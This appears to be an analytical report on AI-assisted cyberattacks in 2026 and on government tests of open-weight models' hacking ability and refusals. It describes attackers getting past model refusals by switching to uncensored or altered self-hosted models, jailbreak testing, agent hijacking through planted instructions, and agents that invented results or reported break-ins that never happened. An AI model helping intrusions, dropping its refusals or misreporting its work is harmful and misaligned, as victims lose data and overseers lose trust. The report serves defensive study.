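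Guardrails also don't explain why the operator preferred DeepSeek to other Chinese models. The operator had configured Qwen, GLM, Kimi and MiniMax too, but ran only two sessions in the tool that gave access to them. Unit 42 does not report that any of them refused a request.

Simpler reasons may have mattered as much. The operator already used DeepSeek for the news feed. DeepSeek was also easy to access, since the server connected to it directly but reached Claude Code and Codex through an outside intermediary, which Unit 42 believes was meant to make the operator harder to trace. Cost probably mattered too. Researchers at TeamT5, a Taiwanese security company, told NDTV in August 2026 that Chinese hackers like DeepSeek because it is cheap to run and has lax restrictions on cyberattacks. They had recorded no incidents involving Kimi K3, a more capable Chinese model, which they believe is too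 expensive for hackers.

TeamT5's chief analyst, Charles Li, said that the guardrails on Western models were stricter and took much more effort to bypass, which fits Unit 42's explanation. Guardrails were probably one reason the operator chose DeepSeek, but the files cannot show that they were the deciding one.

The agent sent its requests to DeepSeek's own service, using an access key, so this was not a case of self-hosting. IANS emphasises that the model was open-weight and freely available, but the operator did not download it. DeepSeek could therefore have refused requests and closed the account, as OpenAI did, but Unit 42 does not mention DeepSeek doing either.

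### Whether refusals stop attackers or divert them

OpenAI could see that it had refused the operator, but not what the operator did next. For a study, Cisco Talos, the threat research group of the network company Cisco, collected logs that AI tools had left on the machines of people who used them for attacks, fraud and security testing. The logs record what users asked for, how the model answered and, in some cases, where the users went after a refusal.

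Talos concludes that guardrails gave little protection. Most attackers in the study got models to comply without any sophisticated technique, whichever model or platform they used. The individual cases vary more than that conclusion suggests.

One Spanish-speaking attacker built an agent to attack small applications inside Telegram that handle cryptocurrency. The first model refused to look for weaknesses in them, but this only delayed the attacker, who spent a lot of time trying to persuade it and then switched to an uncensored model, meaning one without the usual refusals. That model did the work quickly. The agent then went through a list of applications by itself. It copied a database with over 1,300 users and several hundred cryptocurrency wallet records from at least one of them, and prepared a withdrawal.

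In another case, an attacker who seemed to control nearly 2,000 Android televisions asked the model for software that would use them to flood websites with traffic. The model built a basic version, began to object as the purpose became clear, and kept objecting. Talos says this late refusal accomplished little because the tool already existed. That may understate its effect, since the attacker barely understood the code and depended on the model for every repair. Talos itself says the attacker would have needed the model's help again to make money from the tool.

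Other refusals held, at least within the conversation. Models frequently asked for proof of permission before testing a company's systems, and one would run only checks that changed nothing. A model working for a Brazilian operator declined to run attack code against a live website and to build a form for stealing login details. But in other sessions the same operator got help with an attack that tried about 1.9 million passwords on a website's logins and found none that worked. This inconsistency is a weakness because an attacker can ask repeatedly and needs a model to agree only once.

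What people achieved depended heavily on their skill. Novices in the study could produce malicious software that technically worked, but they struggled to improve or repair it. More capable attackers built systems that ran for months. The operators of one automated framework compromised a series of targets, mostly in Southeast Asia, and Talos found little or no sign that a model had refused their requests. Refusals therefore seem most likely to stop people who can't do the work themselves and don't know of an alternative. A refusal only delays someone who can set up a different model or write the missing code.

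The study cannot show how often refusals stop an attack. Talos doesn't publish how many attackers it examined or what share of requests the models refused. It also has only the logs that people left unprotected, and it is most likely to have missed the people whom guardrails stopped. Anyone who gave up after a first refusal would have left a short record with no attack in it, which researchers could easily overlook. Talos's evidence shows that refusals divert some attackers, but it gives weaker support to its broader conclusion that guardrails do little.

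Diverting an attacker to another model can still help defenders. It takes up the attacker's time and may leave them with a less capable model, though government testers have had to measure how much less capable. But an attacker who leaves OpenAI for a more permissive provider or a self-hosted model also leaves a company that bans such accounts. Each provider's refusals are therefore less effective if attackers can easily find another model that will help them.

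Some attackers don't need to switch to weakly guarded models. A newsletter from the Center for AI Safety, summarising TeamT5's findings, reports that some Chinese hacking groups have used American models successfully, including Claude Code. Unit 42's *An AI-Assisted Cyber Attack* describes a ransomware attacker whose agents breached a company's network. During the ransom negotiations, the attacker said the agents ran on frontier models, the most capable available. The attacker had a reason to sound formidable and Unit 42 does not identify the models, so this is weak evidence about any provider's guardrails. The break-in itself is better documented. The agents used more than 50 known attack techniques, and Unit 42 estimates that human teams would have needed about two weeks to do the same.

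## The 2026 campaign that breached more than 100 companies' websites

In the autumn of 2026, a Chinese-speaking hacker used AI agents to attack more than 1,200 websites, mostly online shops. The agents broke into sites belonging to more than 100 companies, whereas the agent used by the lone operator in Zhuhai had failed in both its attempts.

Snorre Fagerland, principal threat researcher at the security company NorForge, watched the attacks for about two weeks as they happened. NorForge published his findings on 19 October in *Inside Cairn* (2026), which does not name the victims. Reuters did its own review of the hacker's records and identified several victims, including the farm equipment maker Deere. Claims Journal republished the Reuters story as *How One Hacker Used AI Agents And A Few Thousand Bucks* (2026).

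### How open control panels exposed the campaign

The hacker ran the agents with Cairn, an open-source framework in which several agents work together on one problem. Users follow the work on a control panel, a web page that should require a login. In September 2026 the Israeli company Gambit Security had recovered a criminal's server and found Cairn among the tools on it. Fagerland knew that people often leave the panels of such tools unprotected, so he searched for them using services that index internet-connected machines.

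Most of the panels Fagerland found required a login. But from about 2 October he found more than 20 open ones that were probably in criminal use, and new ones kept appearing while he searched. He attributes 14 of them to a single Chinese-speaking group because they had similar targets, language and instructions. Those 14 held more than 1,100 "projects", as Cairn calls separate tasks. Fagerland is highly confident that this activity was malicious, but he says only that the panels are "likely" connected. Reuters describes one hacker and Fagerland's report describes a group, so the number of people involved is uncertain.

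Other criminals had left control panels open. One stole a large quantity of credit card data, and another tried to get agents to rob a cryptocurrency exchange. All of them seemed to want money. Fagerland saw no obvious work by state hackers, but he assumes they know how to secure a control panel. His sample therefore leaves out any attackers who secured their panels.

The open panels put the victims at further risk. Anyone who found one could see the sites the agents had attacked, the weaknesses they had discovered and the passwords and access keys they had collected. NorForge counted hundreds of these secrets, and 11% still worked in an automated check, according to Radar Digital's *AI agents breach more than 100 sites with Cairn tool* (2026). Some panels seemed to belong to legitimate security testers, who had exposed their own clients in the same way.

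NorForge kept the panels' addresses secret and worked with Reuters to warn the affected organisations. It also tried to get the malicious panels taken offline, but only their hosting companies could do that, and some panels stayed online during the investigation.

### What the hacker asked for and what the agents did

A Cairn user gives each project a starting point and a goal. The agents keep a shared record of what they have found and what they plan to try next, and each agent checks it before choosing a step. If one agent finds a forgotten login page, the others can use that discovery immediately. A person can add hints to the record but doesn't have to. Cairn's author, who uses the name "le1xia0", wrote on X that the software was not designed for hacking or intended for harmful use.

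The Chinese-speaking hacker began on 25 September by targeting shops in the United States, Canada, Australia and Japan. The instructions outlined the preferred tactics in fewer than 100 Chinese characters, about a short paragraph in English.

The agents could work from such short instructions partly because someone had already chosen their targets, a task that had taken up much of the Zhuhai agent's session. In a typical task that Fagerland translated, the sites came from a list of real shops with a certain amount of traffic, and software had confirmed that each one accepted orders. He believes the hacker had also largely automated the supply of tasks.

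A successful break-in typically took about 23 hours, so a hundred of them took about 2,300 hours of work. When Reuters counted the attempts, the campaign had been running for only about three weeks, or roughly 500 hours. The hacker must therefore have had four or five projects running at once on average, even without counting the failures, which is more than one person could have watched closely.

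In one case that impressed Fagerland, the agents found no weakness in a big company's main public application, so they searched for other systems connected to the company. They found a control panel open to the internet and noticed a subtle flaw in how it processed data. After hours of trial and error, they reported that they could make the server run their commands. Fagerland told Reuters that this was "not script kiddie stuff", meaning it was beyond amateurs who run other people's attack tools.

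Persistence probably explains part of the difference from the Zhuhai case. That agent took one published weakness at a time and looked for systems that had it, while the Cairn agents stayed with one site for most of a day and could use any weakness it had. The long effort also gives defenders who read their website's logs a chance to detect the attack, because 23 hours of probing should leave plenty of traces there.

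### What the victims confirmed

The count of breaches comes from the hacker's panels, where the agents recorded their own results. It should be treated with some caution because, during the 2025 espionage campaign, Claude reported break-ins that never happened. NorForge therefore checked some of the results directly and found, on the attacked sites, tools for regaining access. The Taiwanese news report *駭客用AI代理入侵網站，Cairn逾20個控制台曝露紀錄* (林, 2026) describes one check, which found that the hidden page the agents said they had installed on a large hardware parts supplier's website was still there.

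Some tasks ended when the agents had confirmed a weakness, 林 explains, while others required lasting access, so a finished project was not always a break-in. According to Radar Digital, NorForge warns that different groups had different criteria for calling an operation complete. The figure of more than 100 companies is therefore well supported as an order of magnitude, but nobody has published a check of every case.

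Few of the companies have said anything:

| Company | Response to Reuters |
|---|---|
| Deere | Took "necessary remediation actions" and had "no indication that sensitive information was accessed" |
| SharkNinja, which makes home appliances | The attack hit a separate site that held only product support information, and the company had contained the threat |
| Cummins, which makes engines | Was investigating a report of a possible attack on a website that an outside supplier runs |
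| Two smaller businesses | Acknowledged that the hacker had compromised them |
| Other victims listed on the panels | Did not return messages |

Going by these answers, the campaign was less damaging than the famous names make it sound. A break-in at a site with product manuals is much less serious than one at SharkNinja's internal network, and Cummins may not have been running the affected site at all. Both break-ins would still count as successes for the hacker.

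Reuters could not establish how much data the hacker had taken. Even a reliable figure from October might understate the campaign's harm. Fagerland thinks the group wanted lasting access to shops and payment systems to make money from them later. A shop that had lost nothing by mid-October could still lose its customers' card details in December if nobody had found and removed the hacker's way back in.

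### What each attempt cost

Fagerland estimated that the campaign used about $5,000 worth of tokens, the small pieces of text that AI companies count to bill for the use of their models. Divided by the number of sites, that is a very low price per attack.

| Measure | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Model cost per attempt | $5,000 ÷ 1,200 sites | about $4 |
| Success rate | 100 companies ÷ 1,200 sites | about 1 in 12 |
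| Model cost per success | $5,000 ÷ 100 companies | $50 |

The $5,000 is NorForge's estimate, made without seeing how many tokens the agents used. Radar Digital reports that NorForge assumed an average of about $5 per project and a success rate of about 10%, which also gives $50 per success. Both calculations rest on the same guess about token use, so one does not confirm the other. If the agents used three times as many tokens as NorForge estimated, a breach cost $150.

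The $50 estimate already includes the cost of failed and interrupted runs, including the other eleven attempts. It leaves out the servers, the work of building the target lists and the automated supply of tasks, and the hacker's own time.

Labour could easily cost more than the models did. If one person worked full time on the campaign for three weeks and valued their time at $50 an hour, the 120 hours would add $6,000 and raise the cost per breach to about $110. That is more than double the published figure, but far less than the cost of doing the agents' work by hand. At the same hourly rate, 23 hours of manual work on a single site would cost $1,150, not counting failed attempts.

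The hacker may also have paid less than the listed price, or nothing, if the model accounts belonged to someone else. Testers running models on simulated networks can measure these costs much more precisely, but they do not have to find real targets or avoid detection.

### Which targets become worth attacking

At $4 per attempt and a success rate of one in twelve, attacks are profitable if the average successful break-in earns the attacker more than about $50. Including the labour in the example above raises that to $110. Access to a small shop's payment page could plausibly be worth that much, although no figures exist for what this hacker earned.

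Attackers who pay skilled people need to choose their targets carefully, because time spent on a worthless site wastes wages. When an attempt costs $4, it is cheaper to attack every site on the list and find out afterwards which ones were valuable. Old support sites and pages run by suppliers used to offer too little to justify a skilled intruder's time, and their owners often give them less attention too.

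After a failed attempt, the attacker could also try all 1,200 sites again for only about another $5,000 when a better model or a newly discovered weakness comes along.

Even when break-ins are cheap, making money from them takes time and carries a risk of arrest, because somebody still has to sell the stolen card numbers, negotiate a ransom or find a buyer for the access. A hacker with 100 compromised sites may not be able to exploit them all. This might be why Fagerland saw the group preparing to make money more than actually making it, though he watched them for only a short time.

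Because these campaigns cost so little, slightly better security will not make them unprofitable. If every shop on the list had improved enough to halve the success rate, each breach would have cost $100 in model use, which would have deterred few attackers. The improvement would still have been worthwhile, because about 50 companies would have avoided a break-in.

### DeepSeek, Claude Code and the question of guardrails

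Reuters reported that the hacker appeared to be using both DeepSeek and Claude Code. Unit 42 considers DeepSeek's safety controls minimal, but Anthropic guards its hosted models with filters, monitoring and account bans. The campaign is therefore poor evidence that weak guardrails caused the breaches.

An investigator would need to know which model did which part of the work before blaming DeepSeek's guardrails. DeepSeek may have carried out the break-ins while Claude Code wrote harmless supporting software, or Claude Code may have done the difficult steps. The investigator would also need to know whether either model refused requests and, if so, what the hacker did next. The panels show the agents' progress towards a goal, not a provider's record of requests and refusals.

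If part of the work passed through Anthropic's service, the company's safeguards did not end the campaign in its first three weeks, though they may have slowed it or blocked some accounts. DeepSeek's role is even less clear, because the hacker may have used either the company's service or a downloaded copy of its model.

### The February 2026 judgement on autonomy

In February 2026 the *International AI Safety Report* judged that fully autonomous attacks were still limited, because agents lost track of where they were in a task and could not recover on their own from simple errors.

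That description fit the best-known attacks at the time. In early 2026 a Russian-speaking criminal used commercial AI tools to compromise more than 600 firewalls, devices that control the traffic entering a network, in 55 countries. A summary in the OECD's *AI-Augmented Cyberattack Compromises 600+ FortiGate Firewalls Globally* (2026) describes AI-generated scripts that helped the attacker process data, find targets and move through networks. Despite the campaign's scale, the attacker relied on weak passwords and on management access left open to the internet, and ran the campaign himself with help from the AI tools.

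People were still closely involved in some attacks that summer. Gambit Security studied a group of Russian-speaking extortionists who had used the coding agent Cursor to break into seven organisations. Many of the agent's commands failed at first, and the hackers rewrote their instructions until some of them worked, according to eSecurity Planet's *Russian-Speaking Hackers Used Cursor AI in Attacks on Seven Companies, Report Says*. Eyal Sela, Gambit's threat intelligence director, estimated that AI had made the hackers 30–50% faster.

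The Cairn campaign is much stronger evidence of autonomy. Fagerland told Reuters that commercially available agents could now complete complex intrusions from start to finish without human intervention. The hacker had listed the target sites and set the goal and general tactics, and an intrusion counted as finished once the agents had a way into the web server. Within those limits, the agents kept working for most of a day, dropped approaches that had failed and found others. The February report had found these abilities lacking. Cairn's shared record may have helped, since an agent that loses its place can look up what the others have already done.

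The February judgement is therefore out of date for break-ins at ordinary websites. The campaign provides less evidence about later stages, such as moving through a large internal network and deciding which data to steal. Operators supervised those stages in the 2025 espionage campaign, and Fagerland's best example ends when the agents gain control of a server.

Reliability also matters less in a campaign than in a single attack. An agent that fails eleven times out of twelve would be a poor choice for breaking into one particular bank, but it is good enough for someone who will accept any hundred shops out of 1,200. Some attempts may have failed because of the agents and others because the sites were well protected, but at this price the hacker did not need to know which.

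Other evidence from the same months suggests that attackers are giving AI agents more of the work. Reuters reports that in September Gambit documented another series of agent-driven attacks, in which criminals broke into 25 companies and stole at least 600,000 credit card records. Google's threat analysts have seen attackers use autonomous agents more often to steal login details, tamper with software supply chains and extort victims, according to the OECD's *AI Agents Enable Rapid Credential Theft and Data Extortion in Cyberattacks* (2026).

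### One operator with twelve agents

*BOSSAI*, published by the security company Acronis on 4 November 2026, gives a better idea of how guardrails can affect an attacker. It describes a single operator in Taiwan who built a system of 12 agents. Some maintained the system, while others looked for weaknesses and attacked. They targeted hundreds of organisations in 11 countries, including banks, universities, military systems and government emergency services.

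Commercial models helped the operator build the infrastructure but resisted every request to find or exploit a weakness. Several responded with requests for proof that the work was legal and refused to continue when the operator provided none. Chinese open-weight models also refused, and their refusals included lectures on cybercrime law.

The operator then turned to self-hosted models altered to remove their refusals. These models were less capable, and the operator's limited computing power reduced their performance further. Acronis found that the agents invented results, made frequent mistakes and produced more material than one person could handle.

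Some of the trouble came from the operator's settings, which told the agents not to bother the operator and gave them a great deal of freedom to decide for themselves. They skipped a Honduran military base, which might have been a valuable target, because they judged it outside their task. An approval step would have let the operator correct them, but it would have taken up the time that automation was supposed to save.

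This case is clearer evidence than the Zhuhai case that refusals can push an attacker towards a worse model, because Acronis could follow the operator from the refusals to the self-hosted replacements and see what the operator lost by switching. It also complicates Cisco Talos's conclusion that guardrails give little protection, though one operator's experience cannot show how common such difficulties are.

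The weaker models were still dangerous. Acronis confirmed breaches at universities and emergency services providers, and the operator took medical records and other personal data. The hacker behind the Cairn campaign apparently had better models and broke into more than 100 companies, but the theft of medical and personal data is probably worse for the people affected than anything that happened on SharkNinja's product support site.

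## Government tests of open-weight models on cyber tasks

In the Acronis case, the models' own weaknesses are hard to separate from the effects of the operator's settings and limited computing power. Testers can isolate a model's own ability better because they give every model the same tasks under similar conditions.

Two government institutes published tests of open-weight models on cyber tasks in July 2026. AISI tested DeepSeek V4-Pro and GLM-5.2, which Z.ai had released in June. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology, evaluated GLM-5.2 in its *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026).

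Both compared the open-weight models with closed models, whose weights stay with the developer. The difference is usually expressed as a lag, meaning how much earlier a closed model of about the same ability came out. AISI regards the lag as time to prepare. Defenders with access to the strongest closed models can use them to find and fix weaknesses before attackers can download an equally capable model.

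### Short tasks and a 32-step attack

AISI gave the models 70 narrow tasks, each testing a skill such as finding a weakness in a program or breaking weak encryption. Eighteen tasks suit a technical person with little security knowledge, 25 suit someone with one to three years in the field, 19 require three to ten years' experience, and eight require more than ten. Each model had five attempts at every task.

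GLM-5.2 succeeded about as often as Claude Opus 4.6 and OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex, the best closed models of February 2026, which puts it four months behind. It matched them at all four levels of difficulty, although the hardest level had only eight tasks, so the result there is less certain. DeepSeek V4-Pro matched Claude Opus 4.5, which came out five months earlier. The institute had measured a lag of six to ten months in unpublished tests of open-weight models from January to September 2025.

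AISI uses cyber ranges to test whether a model can carry out a whole attack, which the narrow tasks don't show. These ranges are simulated networks for testing attack and defence safely. The best-known one, The Last Ones, is a company network of about 20 machines. The attack has 32 steps, starts with the attacker already having access to the network, and would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. Each model had ten runs of up to 100 million tokens each.

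On average, GLM-5.2 got as far as Opus 4.5, a model almost seven months older. It matched Opus 4.6 up to step 11 and then stalled. DeepSeek V4-Pro did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and was not among the best closed models at hacking even when new. On this range, DeepSeek's model must therefore be further behind the best closed models than AISI's headline figure of four to seven months.

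AISI considers the range results weaker evidence than the narrow-task results, partly because it has far fewer ranges than tasks. One awkward step can also distort the result for an entire range, since the steps are sequential and a model that fails at step 12 can't attempt step 13.

The step count also doesn't show why a model stalled. GLM-5.2 may have lacked the skill to get past a particular defence, or it may have lost track of a password it had found five steps earlier. The difference matters to defenders because attackers can partly make up for poor memory with better software around the model, such as the shared record that the Cairn agents used. That software would not help much if the model lacked the skill.

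### What the attempts cost

The open-weight models were much cheaper to run.

| What AISI priced | Closed model | Open-weight model |
|---|---|---|
| One range run of 100 million tokens | Opus 4.5 or 4.6: about $85 | GLM-5.2: about $46 |
| One range run of 100 million tokens | Opus 4.5 or 4.6: about $85 | DeepSeek V4-Pro: $1.19 |
| One narrow task that both models always solved | Opus 4.6: $15.17 | GLM-5.2: $6.12 |
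| One narrow task that both models always solved | Opus 4.5: $12.50 | DeepSeek V4-Pro: $0.28 |

An attacker could run DeepSeek V4-Pro about 44 times for the price of one task with Opus 4.5. This supports TeamT5's explanation that DeepSeek is popular with Chinese hackers because it is cheap to run.

On hard tasks, the price advantage is smaller than it looks. The figures for narrow tasks cover only those that both models solved every time, so they exclude any task the cheaper model sometimes failed. Extra attempts help if a model sometimes succeeds, but 44 runs that all stall at the same step achieve no more than one. The cyber range figures are also prices per run, not per success, and DeepSeek, at $1.19 per run, completed fewer steps than the more expensive model.

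AISI calculated these costs from the developers' advertised prices but ran the open-weight models through other providers. Actual costs may therefore differ, especially for someone who self-hosts a model.

### GLM-5.2's scores in the American assessment

CAISI reached nearly the same conclusion with different tests. It judged that GLM-5.2 was probably the most capable open-weight model at cyber tasks when it was released, and about as capable as Opus 4.6. The strongest closed models were still well ahead.

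| Test | GLM-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 | Claude Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench | 21.4% | 38.1% | 40.7% | 57.2% |
| CTF-Archive | 39.3% | 48.4% | 70.5% | 65.6% |

Researchers at Carnegie Mellon University developed ExploitBench to test exploit development, which is writing working attack code for a known weakness. Its 41 tasks are all based on real weaknesses in a component of the Chrome browser. A model earns partial credit for progress, from crashing the component to taking control of it. CTF-Archive consists of 285 difficult security puzzles in which the solver must break into a system to find a hidden piece of text.

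To turn such scores into a single measure of ability, CAISI borrows a method from school examinations called item response theory. Each model *i* has an ability θᵢ and each task *j* a difficulty δⱼ, and the model's chance of solving the task is

1 / (1 + e^−(θᵢ − δⱼ))

A model whose ability equals the task's difficulty succeeds half the time. A statistical program finds the abilities and difficulties that best fit all the results, so models can be compared even if they were not tested on exactly the same tasks. On the scale the institute uses for its charts, 400 extra points multiply the odds of success by ten, raising a 50% chance to about 91%.

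The method assumes that one number can describe a model's ability at every kind of cyber task. The range results are a reason to doubt this, because GLM-5.2 equalled Opus 4.6 on short tasks but fell behind it in a long attack. An average over mostly short tasks will hide that weakness.

CAISI also tested agent hijacking, in which an outsider takes control of an agent by hiding instructions in material it reads. This threatens the organisation that uses the agent. The testers put GLM-5.2 in a simulated office and planted attacks in its emails, calendar and documents. None of 31 publicly known attacks succeeded. An automated system also searched for attacks tailored to each model. It took longer to hijack GLM-5.2 than the other open-weight models, but less time than it took to hijack the American closed ones.

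These results are encouraging for organisations that self-host GLM-5.2. The institute ran the downloaded model on its own servers without extra filters, so the resistance to hijacking came from the model itself. However, the simulated office is a fairly simple setting, and hijackers have more ways to reach an agent with access to more systems.

### Why testers disagree about refusals

SaferAI, a nonprofit, also tested GLM-5.2 and found that it refused none of the hacking tasks, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. CAISI found that the same model refused most malicious cyber requests. Both findings can be correct, because the testers probably made different requests.

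CAISI ran two tests of its own, and they gave opposite results. One tested GLM-5.2 with 30 single requests for help with attacks, including sabotage and writing harmful code. Each request had an openly malicious or unauthorised purpose, and GLM-5.2 refused most of them. The testers then repeated the requests with publicly known jailbreaks, which are wordings meant to get past a model's refusals. GLM-5.2 still refused most requests, and even the most effective jailbreak tended to make its answers less detailed.

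The other test used ten ExploitBench tasks, in which the model worked as an agent for up to 300 messages. The work was just as useful to an attacker, but nobody stated a malicious purpose. GLM-5.2 never refused. With only ten tasks, a refusal rate as high as about 25% could still have produced no refusals by chance. But SaferAI's result also suggests few refusals, and DeepSeek V4-Pro refused only occasionally in AISI's tests, without stopping them.

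SaferAI's tasks were a benchmark of hacking ability, so they were probably closer to the ten exploit-development tasks than to the 30 openly malicious requests. Reports that GLM-5.2 "refuses nothing" and that it "refuses most malicious requests" therefore describe different parts of its behaviour. It seems to refuse when the user states a harmful purpose, and much less often when the work is only potentially harmful.

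Claude Opus 4.7 refused so consistently that SaferAI could not finish the cyber benchmark with it. A model that refuses based on the type of work is harder for attackers to use, but it also turns away people with good reasons to ask, such as SaferAI's testers. GLM-5.2 is more convenient for defenders, including the Hugging Face team that used it to investigate a break-in, but its refusals depend on what users choose to reveal about their intentions.

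A refusal rate is therefore meaningful only alongside the requests used to measure it. For an organisation choosing a model, the results on the 30 malicious requests indicate how the model would respond to a careless insider who says what the stolen data are for. The results on the ten exploit-development tasks are more relevant to a skilled attacker, who has no reason to mention a victim.

### How much misuse a refusal test can reveal

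CAISI calls its results on safeguards a lower bound on misuse. The testers used the weights as Z.ai released them and tried to influence the model only through prompts. Anyone who has the weights can also undo the refusal training.

If a model refuses 27 of 30 malicious requests in a test, users can get at least three harmful answers from it, but an altered copy of the model might answer all 30.

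An altered copy may be less capable, as the operator in the Acronis case found. But attackers can keep both versions and use the altered copy only for tasks the original refuses. GLM-5.2 did not refuse any of the exploit-development tasks, so an attacker would not need an altered copy for that work.

The bound applies to people who host the model themselves. CAISI did not test Z.ai's own service, where additional filters might block some requests that the model would answer. It warns that tests of hosted versions could give different results, especially on security and safeguards.

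The capability scores are probably slightly low too, according to AISI, which made no special effort to get the best performance out of the open-weight models. Its testers had a few weeks to test several models, while a determined attacker could spend months improving the instructions and software around one.

### Kimi K3 and the models that followed

In July, AISI was unsure whether open-weight models would match the large improvement that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 had brought in April. Moonshot AI, a company in Beijing, released Kimi K3 on 16 July, and AISI and CAISI tested it together. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that the model was better than GLM-5.2 but well short of the best closed models.

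Kimi K3 scored 32% on ExploitBench, and GLM-5.2 scored 24%. (The earlier American assessment had given GLM-5.2 21.4%, and neither institute explains the difference.) Shen (2026) reported in *China's Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* that the leading American models averaged 76.2%. The gap was widest at the most serious level, where the best closed models gained the ability to run their own code on the target in an average of 20 of the 41 tasks, while Kimi K3 did so in none.

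Kimi K3 did better on The Last Ones, a 32-step attack. It reached step 17 on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the most capable American models. It completed the attack in one run out of ten, so the other nine must have ended at about step 15 on average. The two best closed models completed it in six and seven runs out of ten. Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting any of this.

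Irregular's *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* supports the finding that Kimi K3 had become better at long attacks. Irregular, a company that tests AI models for security risks, ran the model on its own servers. Kimi K3 was the first open-weight model to solve one of Irregular's multi-stage attack scenarios in the company's tests. No publicly tested model of any kind had solved one by the end of 2025, and closed models began to do so in early 2026. GLM-5.2 had often completed the reconnaissance or an early part of the break-in but had never finished a scenario. In a harder set of tests, which involved finding new weaknesses in real software, Kimi K3 made progress but produced no confirmed result.

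Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 in August but held back the weights for two weeks to test and strengthen its safety controls, because it considered the model so capable at finding and exploiting weaknesses, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). Developers of open-source programs often publish a security fix before the updated program reaches users. Researchers at Epoch AI, an institute that tracks AI progress, later showed that GLM-5.3 could use such fixes to write working attacks on six releases of the Firefox browser, at a cost of roughly $1,000 each, according to *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap* (Lee, 2026). Such an attack would require only one click from the victim. Anyone could already study the fixes, but at this price many more attackers can afford to use them before users are protected.

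When Moonshot introduced Kimi K3.1 Pro in October, it said it had reduced the model's ability to carry out cyberattacks (AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model as fears grow* (2026)). It published the weights in November. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) nevertheless found that the model matched Claude Mythos 5, a closed model from June, on three new ranges with stronger security than The Last Ones. Kimi K3.1 Pro was the first open-weight model to reach that level.

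On Doing Life, one of the new ranges, Kimi K3.1 Pro completed the attack in three runs out of ten and Mythos 5 in two, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *UK AISI says open-weight Kimi K3.1 Pro matches Claude Mythos 5* (2026). A difference of one run could easily be due to chance, so the result doesn't show that the Kimi model is the better attacker. The Kimi model refused no tasks. The testers had switched off Mythos 5's safeguards but used the Kimi model as supplied through Moonshot's service, so it would not have refused these tasks for an ordinary user either.

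The effect of Moonshot's reductions is hard to judge because no one has publicly tested the model without them. They may have lowered its performance, but it still reached the level that closed models had reached in June.

*Open-Weight Kimi K3.1 Pro Matches Claude Mythos 5 in UK Cyber Tests* (Faisal, 2026) reports that a successful run cost about $42. If failed runs cost about the same and three in ten runs succeeded, each success would cost about $140. That is close to the cost per breached company in the Cairn campaign, including labour, but that campaign's agents entered public websites, while agents on the test range start inside a company's network.

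### Simulated networks and real ones

The Last Ones is easier to attack than a real network because it has no staff looking for intruders and no defensive software, and models are not penalized for actions that would set off an alarm. Its designers also built in a route to the goal. UK AISI and CAISI therefore conclude only that Kimi K3 can attack small, weakly defended company systems when someone directs it to and gives it initial access.

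An agent on the range can try a stolen password on all 20 machines, fail on 19 of them and carry on. In a real company, those failures might lock the account and alert someone, who could disconnect the first machine before the agent reached the second. An equally skilled agent could therefore succeed on the range and fail in the company. Methods that rely on patient trial and error, like the Cairn agents', are likely to lose the most effectiveness when someone is monitoring the network.

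The range also skips the first part of an attack, which is getting into the network. The agent in Zhuhai failed at that stage because it never found a system it could enter. To estimate how often a whole attack would succeed, one would have to multiply the success rate on the range by the chance of getting in. If an agent got into one network in twelve, roughly the Cairn agents' success rate with websites, and completed the attack in one in ten of those, it would succeed about once in 120 attempts, far less often than the one in ten for the range alone. These rates come from different models and targets, so the result is only an illustration.

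The newer ranges give some idea of how much defences help. Every machine on Doing Life runs antivirus software, and the network protects its traffic and disables weaker ways of logging in. Mythos 5 had come close to completing The Last Ones in July, according to The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago*, but finished only two of ten runs on Doing Life. The two networks differ in other ways, so not all of the drop is due to the defences. The result still fits the idea that ordinary security measures make these attacks fail more often without preventing them.

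The built-in route matters less for the strongest closed models. AISI's hardest range, Zero Energy, has better security controls and no built-in route, and neither Kimi K3.1 Pro nor Mythos 5 completed it. But AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that both OpenAI models, with their cyber safeguards switched off, solved it in every completed run by finding routes the designers had not planned.

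A range may also make agents look less dangerous than they are, because a model on a range has to break into the network it is given, whereas criminals can move on to an easier one or step in when an agent gets stuck. Success on a range is therefore a poor estimate of the risk to any particular company, but a reasonable guide to whether a model could succeed against the weakest ones.

### Why estimates of the lag differ

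In October 2026 Epoch AI estimated that open-weight models were six to seven months behind on cyber tasks (Barry, *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*). Other estimates range from three months to nearly seven. Lyptus Research, which measures how long a person would need for the tasks a model can complete, estimates 5.7 months (The Decoder, *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months*). The lowest estimate puts Kimi K3.1 Pro 93 days behind, but it is for general ability (Raschka 2026, *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*).

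| Source and date | Open-weight model | Basis of comparison | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Decoder, on Lyptus Research, 2026 | Several | Length of cyber tasks | 5.7 months |
| AISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 | Narrow cyber tasks | 4 months |
| AISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 | Cyber ranges | Just under 7 months |
| CAISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 | Combined cyber tests | About 4 months |
| Barry, October 2026 | GLM-5.3 | Index of cyber tests | 6–7 months |
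| AISI, December 2026 | Kimi K3.1 Pro | New cyber ranges | About 4–5 months, from the release dates |
| Raschka, December 2026 | Kimi K3.1 Pro | General ability | About 3 months |

The estimates differ partly because AISI and Epoch AI measure the lag differently. AISI compares release dates, so its four-month lag for GLM-5.2 doesn't change over time, whereas Epoch AI counted back from October. In *The Epoch Brief*, Mantell and Stewart (2026) give GLM-5.3 a score of 160 on Epoch AI's cyber index, between GPT-5.4 from March (157) and GPT-5.5 from April (162). Those two GPT models were six to seven months old in October, but only four to five months old when Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 in August. AISI's method would therefore have given a lag of four to five months, so the October estimate is not evidence that open-weight models had fallen further behind since July.

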